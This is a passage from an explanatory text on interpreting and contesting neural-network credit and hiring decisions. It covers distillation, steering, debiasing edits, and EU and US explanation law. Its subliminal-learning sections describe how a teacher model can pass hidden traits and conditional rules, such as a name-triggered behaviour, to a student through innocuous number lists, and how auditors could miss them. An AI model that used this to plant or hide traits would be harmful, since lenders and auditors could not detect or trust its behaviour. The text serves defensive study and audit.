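KBANN misclassified 4 of 106 DNA sequences when tested on recognising promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to read a gene, while an ordinary network misclassified 8. This difference is too small to be strong evidence that KBANN is better, but the biologists' original rules had recognised no promoters, so training clearly improved them.

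### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a student network trains on the outputs of a teacher network. The method resembles TREPAN's, with a network in place of the tree. If the teacher's probabilities are available, training can minimise their distance from the student's, summed over the possible outputs v:

loss = Σ pT(v) · log(pT(v) / pS(v))

If the teacher approves an applicant with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6, the loss is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The loss is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If only the teacher's decisions are available, not its probabilities, the student trains on them as if they were real outcomes.

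A student model can acquire a trait from training data that contain no reference to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

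One training step on the lending network shows how this can happen. Suppose a harsher version of the network has a weight of −4 instead of −2 on h2 in the score, and the lender trains a copy of the original to match the harsher scores. The only training case is applicant 010, who doesn't live in a flagged postcode. The harsher version gives this applicant −3.5 and the copy gives −1.5. With half the squared difference as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the copy's weight on h2 to −2.2, the constant to 0.3, and the weight on past defaults inside h2 to 1.4. The score of applicant 001, who does live in a flagged postcode, then falls from −1.5 to −1.9. Defaults and postcodes both affect the score through h2, so training on a case with defaults also changes the effect of postcodes. In a network that started from different weights, they might act through separate units.

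Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer works only if the teacher and student share a starting model. In their tests, it failed between unrelated models. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

Later experiments show that transfer can occur without a shared start but is far stronger with one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small language models on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, 19% of students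 did so, by a median of 0.8 points. Artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40–92% of the same-model transfer in one model family, but only 5–36% in another.

Conditional rules can be transferred in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number lists, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. A lender's model could presumably acquire a rule about names or postcodes this way without the lender finding any trace of it in the training text.

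Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. An auditor who tests a student under the wrong prompt could therefore miss what it has inherited.

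LoRA strengthens the effect but now appears not to be its only cause. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the step size separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA correction named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning. The stronger effect under LoRA matters because LoRA is a common way to save memory.

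One defence is to keep the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, minimise

loss on the teacher's answers + λ(t) × (distance from the original model's outputs)

The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. Without the penalty, students trained on worked maths solutions from teachers that favoured a particular animal became 3.3 percentage points more likely, on average, to name that animal. With the penalty, the rise was 0.9 points, and maths accuracy improved by 22 points instead of 23. Rewording the prompts was less reliable.

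Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the weight changes instead made transfer stronger. The results may differ because a penalty on outputs directly limits how closely the student can copy the teacher's habits, while a penalty on weights mainly favours simple ways of copying them. A lender cannot assume that a restriction on training will keep hidden traits out.

### Adding a stored direction

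Steering changes a network's internal values while it runs. An analyst averages the values h over two groups of inputs, stores the difference v, and adds a multiple of it to later runs:

v = (mean of h for group 1) − (mean of h for group 2)

h′ = h + α·v

In the lending network, the hidden values (h1, h2) average (0.5, 0) for approved profiles and (0, 1.25) for refused ones, so their difference, v, is (0.5, −1.25). Adding v once raises every score by 3.5. All profiles except 011 then get the loan, and 011 misses it only because its score is exactly 0. Steering with v makes the network more lenient overall but doesn't correct any particular condition in its rule.

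Other stored directions carry a whole task. In 2023, Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving opposites. Adding the resulting "function vector" to a prompt without demonstrations often made the model perform the task. Ilharco and colleagues had applied similar arithmetic to weights in 2022:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − pretrained weights

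new weights = old weights + λ × task vector

A positive λ adds the learned behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Both models need the same layout, and normally the same pretrained weights, because otherwise the same position in the list of weights would have a different role in each.

Steering may also explain much of subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's internal values in roughly one direction, and that training a student on the teacher's number lists gives it a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed over half of the acquired preference. If steering could not make the model prefer an animal, that preference did not transfer either. But one direction does not explain everything. In work by Dubiński and colleagues,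 a student trained on unrelated text learned to count letters with 59.8% accuracy, while the best steering vector reached 48.8%.

Steering can also reveal information that a model's decisions don't show. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Approval rates were almost equal, at 27.1% and 27.3%. They then took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups and added it to 32 approved applications with White-associated names. This turned nearly all the approvals into refusals when applied at high strength in the middle layers. The reverse change had little effect on refused applications with Black-associated names, and the asymmetry was different in a second model.

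This shows that instruction training left a racial signal in place and that amplifying the signal can change a decision. The added difference was 40 times its natural size, so the result doesn't prove that race affects the model's ordinary decisions. Because the signal remains, an auditor should repeat an output test after any further fine-tuning.

### Editing the postcode out of h2

The lending network uses the postcode only in h2 = max(0, P + D − I). To stop the postcode from affecting decisions, the lender can replace P with a fixed number, but has to choose that number.

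| Value that replaces P | Profiles approved | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 001 and 111 become approvals |
| 0.1 | 6 | 001 and 111 become approvals |
| 0.5 | 2 | 000 and 110 become refusals |
| 1 | 2 | 000 and 110 become refusals |

All of these edits make the postcode irrelevant. With a value of 0, the network scores everyone as if they lived in an unflagged postcode, and with a value of 1, as if they lived in a flagged one. The behavior changes at 0.25, where the scores of applicants who meet exactly one of the two remaining conditions drop to 0.

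Using the average as the replacement value would make the policy depend on who applies. If 10% of applicants live in flagged postcodes, the average is 0.1 and six profiles get the loan. If 30% do, the average is 0.3 and only two profiles get it. Choosing the replacement value therefore sets lending policy, just as choosing between "at least one" and "both" does in a written rule.

### An edit to models that screen job applicants

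Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited language models in a similar way. They gave the models real résumés, varied the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The prompts also told the models not to discriminate.

With simple prompts, this instruction nearly eliminated the bias. With realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap between Black and White candidates in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic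 signal did.

For each trait, Karvonen and Marks computed a direction u of length 1 from the difference between the two groups' average internal values. They then moved every value v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

If the groups average 3 and 1 along u, then b is 2. Résumés at 3.4 and 0.7 both move to 2, while everything at right angles to u stays the same. The edit applies to every token and every layer.

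The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The replacement value also mattered. In preliminary tests, setting the value along u to 0 worked for Mistral Small and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

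An edit can equalize interview rates and still change the hiring standard, since a model that rejects everyone also has no gap. Karvonen and Marks therefore checked average acceptance rates in settings without bias, and these changed by at most 1.8 points. The check is also necessary for the lending network, where the midpoint, 0.5, removes the effect of the postcode but halves the number of approved profiles.

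Studies from 2026 partly confirm the bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler found bias in the same direction for race and gender in most models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared fourteen models and found that the direction had reversed between model generations, although one model still favoured names associated with White people and men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender in its hiring task. A lender or employer therefore has to measure the gap in the model and prompt they use. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking models to give reasons reduced bias in some of 18 models and increased it in others, so this is no substitute for editing the model.

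### Rewording and side effects

An edit has to hold when the wording changes but leave unrelated answers alone. The arithmetic of weight editing shows why these aims conflict. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single fact in a language model. Suppose a layer with weights W receives the vector k for the fact's subject, and the editor wants it to output v* instead of W·k. A simplified version of ROME's update is

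W′ = W + (v* − W·k)·kᵀ / (k·k)

For any other input q, the output changes by the same correction times (k·q)/(k·k). A reworded prompt whose vector has a ratio of 0.9 gets 90% of the correction. An unrelated prompt with a ratio of 0.3 gets 30% of it, although it should get none. ROME's full formula reduces this overlap for common inputs.

The evidence is mixed on whether an edit still works when the prompt is reworded. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from short artificial scenarios, and the edit still worked on real résumés with different prompts. It also reduced bias when a college affiliation was the only clue to a candidate's race. But they report that an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly with other prompt templates.

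*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related edit on models that adapt their answers to a user's apparent demographic group. Removing the demographic direction reduced the predicted shift in 15 of 18 settings, and in 16 it did at least as well as a prompt instruction. Removing random directions of matching size changed the answers much less at normal strength, but at high strength it also changed their meaning, so part of a strong edit's effect comes from disturbing the model generally.

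*Centered Ablation* (2026) explains one source of such damage in a model's last layer. If a direction that separates two groups overlaps with a component that nearly all text shares, removing the direction alters ordinary answers and can make the output collapse. The paper proposes subtracting the shared component from the direction first.

Side effects are easy to miss if an editor tests only the cases that needed fixing. Sovrano and colleagues measure how selective an edit is by comparing two groups of cases:

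selectivity = (share of answers changed where the rule applies) − (share changed elsewhere)

Their arithmetic experiments show why the second group matters. Replacing the values of all the influential neurons at once corrected up to 72.8% of a model's wrong answers, but it also ruined nearly all the correct ones. Someone who tested the edit only on the wrong answers would have thought it was successful.

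## Explaining a decision to the person it concerns

Applicant 001 has no steady income, has never defaulted and lives in a flagged postcode. The lending network gives them a score of −1.5, so the lender refuses the loan. An auditor might want the whole rule behind the refusal, but the applicant only wants to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the decision.

### The nearest different decision

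A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the decision. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed searching for the input x′ that is closest to the applicant's own data x and gets the desired output y′. The search minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the network's output and d measures distance. The first part penalises an x′ whose output differs from the desired one, and the program raises λ until the difference is small enough. The second part keeps x′ close to x.

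For applicant 001, let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, y′ be 1, and d be the number of facts that change. Changing nothing scores λ. Adding a past default scores λ + 1, because the network still refuses and one fact has changed. Changing to a steady income (101) or an unflagged postcode (000) scores 1. When λ is above 1, these two changes tie for the lowest score.

A lender could tell an applicant only that "you would have got the loan with a steady income." That is true, but it leaves out the model's use of address as a proxy. The applicant would never learn that someone with the same finances and a different address gets the loan.

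Small technical choices can break the tie without anyone noticing. If f is the score and the target is 0.5, the formula picks the postcode, because applicant 101 scores 2.5 and the formula also penalises overshooting. If the lender sets a higher penalty for changing address than for finding work, the formula picks income. Such a penalty makes sense in advice about what to do next, which researchers call recourse, but it is a poor basis for disclosing what the lender did. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. For a yes-or-no fact this is 0 unless both answers are equally common, so the formula would divide by zero.

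They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, and two are enough for applicant 001. Applicant 011 has nothing in their favour, so no single change would reverse the decision, and three pairs of changes tie as the smallest that would.

### Reason codes in the United States

US lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, short standard phrases that each name a factor. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons and may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, a lender may not omit a principal reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving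 more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A lender can get such codes from a neural network by constraining it to be monotone, so that improving an input never lowers the score. One way is to restrict the signs of the weights during training. The lending network is already monotone. A steady income raises h1, which counts in the applicant's favour, and lowers h2, which counts against them. Past defaults lower h1 and raise h2, and a flagged postcode only raises h2. A ReLU never reverses the direction of these changes.

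The lender therefore knows the best value of each input in advance. It can set one input at a time to its best value and count how many points the score gains.

| Refused applicant | No steady income | Past default | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Applicant 001 would get the reasons "no steady income" and "address", in that order. A lender who printed only the top reason would again leave out the postcode. Fixing the problem behind one code may also not be enough to reverse a refusal. Applicant 011 loses two points for each of the three reasons, but would still be refused if any one of them were removed.

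The order of the reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. One method in the commentary uses people who only just passed. In the lending network these are 000 and 110, who both score 0.5. Half of them have a steady income and none lives in a flagged postcode. If we count the facts equally, applicant 001 falls further short of this group's average on postcode than on income, so the postcode is the main reason.

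Monotonicity makes the reason codes more trustworthy, though it doesn't remove proxies. In an unconstrained network, a higher income could lower some people's scores, and "income too low" would then be false for them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that an opaque algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the actual reason. Circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still in effect. The duty to give reasons itself comes from the Act and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 covered matters such as discriminatory effects, not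 the statement of reasons.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers far more than credit, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or the law authorises it (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

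Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone subject to such a decision the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Those words appear only in the regulation's preamble, in Recital 71, and not in its articles. State and colleagues treat an explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision, since people cannot challenge reasons they do not know.

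Credit bureaus also objected that they don't make the decisions. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, a German bureau, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. SCHUFA matters to nearly every adult in the country. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, notes that the bureau reports storing data on about 68 million people.

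The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the objection on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether a third party, such as a bank, enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The score's influence is easy to see in an Austrian case published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), in which a mail-order company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice after a negative credit report. A customer has much more trouble showing that the score largely determined the outcome when a bank employee considers it together with other documents.

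German courts set different standards for proving that a score determined a decision. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the judges held that showing the score might have influenced the decision was not enough. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) favours the customer more by presuming that a bureau's scores largely determined the decision of a company that pays for them, unless someone shows otherwise. The court also ordered the bureau to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it.

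### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025 what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that the customer can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because the customer could not understand them. The Court said it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result.

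This resembles a request for a counterfactual explanation, but a lender would be unwise to give only the nearest one. For applicant 001, the lender can easily report the effect of each change on its own. A steady income would have led to approval, as would an unflagged postcode, but a past default would have made no difference. The last result is also useful because it tells the applicant that a clean record did not help in this case.

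The ruling also covers trade secrets. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects them, and Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected such a general exclusion. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

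### The German judgments of October 2026

Four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. SCHUFA had already sent each of them a table. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), it listed their scores for the past twelve months, the estimated probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes why the table did not help one of them understand his scores. His probabilities for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the differences.

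The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set this judgment aside "insofar as it was decided against the defendant" (translation by Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The court sent the four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) back to Dresden for a new hearing.

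SCHUFA won the appeals, but the written reasons favour the claimants on several points. If a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot withhold this explanation on the general ground that it would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If a refusal directly follows a score from SCHUFA, the court now presumes that the score caused it, which Hubrig calls the lightning-and-thunder rule.

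The Dresden court must now examine each score separately. The claimants have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, so no bank uses it to make decisions.

Hubrig objects that the court grants people the deeper explanation of how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan. In Hubrig's view, this reduces the right to information to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection is a good one for anyone who wants to check a bureau in advance, but it matters less to applicant 001, who has already been refused.

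The GDPR duties follow from what a decision does to someone, so they apply equally to a neural network, a regression or a list of rules. The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet does not depend on the type of model, and these cases are not about neural networks. Blasek (2025) gives logistic regression as an example of SCHUFA's statistical method. Logistic regression is the single unit from the example of the ten borrowers, with more inputs. According to Blasek, SCHUFA used over 250 criteria for six industry scores. In spring 2026 it began replacing those scores with one based on twelve criteria, and vzbv has since reported complaints about how transparent the new score is.

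Explaining "the weighting" is harder for a network than for a logistic regression. In a logistic regression, each input has one weight, so a flagged postcode shifts the sum z by the same amount for everyone. In the lending network, a flagged postcode subtracts 2 points for most applicants but none for those with a steady income and no default. A single figure for the postcode's weight would be wrong for some applicants, so the lender has to state its effect for the applicant who asks.

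### How much an explanation gives away

Blasek notes that in 2014, under the law before the GDPR, the Federal Court of Justice protected SCHUFA's formula as a secret. How much of a formula an explanation reveals depends on the model and on the form the explanation takes.

A letter telling applicant 001 what the decision would be if each input were changed on its own reveals the network's decisions on four of the eight profiles. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, the same kind of letter would reveal 31 decisions out of more than a billion. A competitor would need a huge number of letters to copy a complicated network this way.

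A simple scorecard gives away more, particularly if the letter contains scores. In the example of the ten borrowers, a flagged postcode lowered the estimated chance of repaying from 80% to 50% for people whose outgoings were in order. Anyone who knows that the model is a logistic regression can work out the weight from these two numbers:

log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.8/0.2) = −1.39

If a bureau's model had this form, stating what the score would be without each item, as the Bayreuth court ordered, could reveal its weights one by one. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for the models that are easiest to explain. This supports the Court of Justice's approach of weighing each case individually, and it means that a lender using a large network has little reason to withhold a few counterfactuals.

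### Newer rights in credit and AI law

The GDPR has a gap when a person makes the final decision and the score is only one factor. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap for loans. Member states had to adopt their national laws by 20 November 2025 (German parliament committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026), and the rules apply from 20 November 2026.

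Under Article 18 of the directive, consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever their credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation covers the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and request a review by a person. Because the request goes to the lender, they do not first have to establish whether the bank or the bureau made the decision.

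Germany's new provision on scoring, section 37a of its data protection act, took effect on the same day. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected in February that the draft banned any use of address data. Under such a ban, explaining the postcode to applicant 001 would be pointless, because the lender would have to choose one of the rules without postcodes. A German lender needs to check the final wording before using postcodes in any score.

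Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

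An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its own starting date is arguable. But it depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants can hardly count on it before December 2027. It also covers only what the Act defines as AI, which may exclude some simple scorecards.

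| Law | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Lender, or bureau if its score was decisive | A solely automated decision with significant effects | How the procedure used their data to reach the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | A credit assessment involving automated processing | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
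| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### What lawyers made of real explanations

None of these laws specifies a technical method. State and colleagues therefore showed legal experts explanations of an automated credit decision and asked whether the explanations would satisfy the GDPR. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive examples (similar applicants with a different outcome). Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

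The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not declare any of the methods compliant. The experts cared most about whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights. A chart of SHAP values might satisfy a data scientist without helping an applicant tell whether the lender used an incorrect number.

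The experts also noted that lenders and applicants have conflicting interests. The lender chooses the explanation and may prefer one that reveals little and is unlikely to prompt a challenge. The income-only explanation for applicant 001 would suit such a lender.

Nine people chosen for their expertise cannot represent the legal profession, and the researchers designed the study before the AI Act included an article on explanations. The study's main finding still fits the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which the test is whether the customer can understand the explanation.

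Technical work from 2026 gives further grounds for doubt. The law requires an explanation that the person concerned can understand, but few of the studies reviewed in *Symbols and Neurons* tested whether people understood the explanations. Shanklin and colleagues showed that tests of faithfulness can conflict, so a lender could choose the test that its preferred explanation passes. SHAP gives the postcode a negative number but does not show whether another postcode would have changed the outcome, which is the kind of information that the Court of Justice mentioned.

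For the lending network, the extracted rule makes a better letter than any of these methods:

*We decided your application automatically. We approve applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: a steady income, no past default, and an address outside postcodes with many defaults. You met one, no past default. We would have approved the loan if you had had a steady income, or if you had lived outside those postcodes.*

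This letter names the proxy, gives both counterfactuals and states how the facts combine. It can do so because the two-of-three rule matches the network on every possible applicant. A lender with a larger network rarely has an exact rule this short, but can still test every "would have" claim in a letter by running the changed application through the version of the network used for the original decision.

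## Contesting a decision

After reading the lender's letter, applicant 001 may accept the refusal and look for steady work before applying again, or they may think the refusal was a mistake and want it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes these two tasks from each other and from defending the system as a whole.

| Purpose of the information | Question | Starting point |
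|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the lender use this model at all? | The lender must show that the model is reliable and fair |
| Recourse | What can I change to get a different decision next time? | The applicant accepts the decision as correct |
| Contestability | Was the decision about me wrong? | The applicant suspects an error and has to find it |

A reliable model can still be wrong about one applicant. The applicant can't count on the lender to help find the error, because a lender may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes.

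The separation should not be too strict. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people deciding whether to contest also need to know what a system is for and how the organisation uses it. For example, someone refused a car loan has reason to doubt the refusal if they learn that the lender built its model for credit cards.

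How much evidence an applicant needs depends on whether they want the decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error and leads to a review, from an overturning standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability uses the triggering standard.

### What counts as a wrong decision

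Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the lender's own aims. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ, here 80%. Three decisions can then differ:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if this applicant would in fact repay.
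- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the probability that someone with the applicant's true facts x repays.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the facts as the lender recorded them.

If 70% of people with applicant 001's facts would repay, refusing all of them is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 70% who would repay. A lender that chooses a high threshold accepts many such refusals. "Normative" here refers only to the lender's aim, whether or not that aim is just.

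Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from these definitions, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The applicant would have repaid | A further fact that overrules the prediction |
| Epistemic | The applicant's true facts warrant a different decision | A wrongly recorded fact, or equally good models that disagree |
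| Somewhere contestable | Someone similar gets an epistemically wrong decision | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

An applicant counts as similar to themselves, so if the records are accurate, an epistemically wrong decision also makes the case somewhere contestable, and that makes the model somewhere inaccurate. The converse implications do not hold. Since most models are wrong about somebody, the two lowest levels, somewhere inaccurate and somewhere contestable, give a lender little reason to reverse a decision.

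### Why explanations point only to the neighbourhood

People often spot a suspicious decision because the explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on 800 German credit records and kept another 200 for testing. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This conflicts with the intuitions that very similar people should get the same decision and that asking for more should not help. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the tree. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%.

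In their proof for counterfactuals, applicant 001 learns that 000, who differs only in postcode, would get the loan. If the same decision is correct for both, the network must be wrong about one of them, because it decides the two cases differently. But the proof does not show which one, and the lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing 000.

The proof is valid, but its main assumption, that the same decision is epistemically correct for both applicants, is demanding. It holds only if their chances of repaying fall on the same side of the threshold. If 85% of people like 000 repay and 70% of people like 001 do, the network's decisions are correct for both. The postcode then counts as a legitimate predictor, even if it predicts only because it is a proxy for ethnicity. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so an applicant who objects to the proxy itself needs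 a different argument.

With repayment records, an applicant can establish more than the theorem suggests. The lender has been lending to people like 000. If the records show that their chance of repaying is above 80%, approving 000 is correct and, under the same assumption, refusing 001 was wrong.

LIME can correctly reveal a fault in a model's estimate even when the resulting decision is right. In an artificial example, each person has a number x between 0 and 1 that equals their chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.5. Above x = 0.5, the model's estimate is 2 − 2x, which falls as the true chance rises. For someone at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the estimate moves in the wrong direction. But the estimate is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, both above the threshold, so approval is the correct decision.

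The claim about Anchors is too strong. The intuition here is a reason rule, such as "anyone who has never defaulted should get a loan". If the rule is correct and covers applicant 001, as the theorem assumes, then refusing them is epistemically wrong by definition, and they need no anchor to prove it. The paper's counterexample avoids this only because its reason rule covers people below 0.5 and the person is at 0.55. In practice, the hard part is showing that a reason rule is correct, since the lender's model implies that it isn't.

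### A fact recorded wrongly

Suppose the lender recorded the wrong address for applicant 001, who actually lives in an unflagged postcode. With the right address, the applicant would be classed as 000, which the network approves. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal was epistemically wrong if the model decides correctly whenever it has the true facts. A lender could reject this condition only by doubting its own model. The proof also works with the weaker condition that the model is right about 000.

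This evidence meets the overturning standard, because the lender only has to correct the record and run the network again. Correcting an error doesn't help every applicant, though. If the lender corrects the postcode of applicant 011, the record becomes 010, which the network also refuses.

Applicants first have to discover the error. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention that ratio. Similarly, "you would have got the loan with a steady income" would not tell applicant 001 that their address is wrong. Showing people their records and asking them to check is simpler and more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model to see whether a correction would change the decision.

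### An equally accurate model that approves

Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure with different random choices and gets 100 networks of similar accuracy, 30 of which approve applicant 001. If approval is correct, 70 networks are wrong about this applicant. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

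The right-hand side is the conflict ratio that Frohnapfel and colleagues use to measure predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues interpret this ratio as a minimum risk of error, provided that the lender has no good reason to prefer the network it chose.

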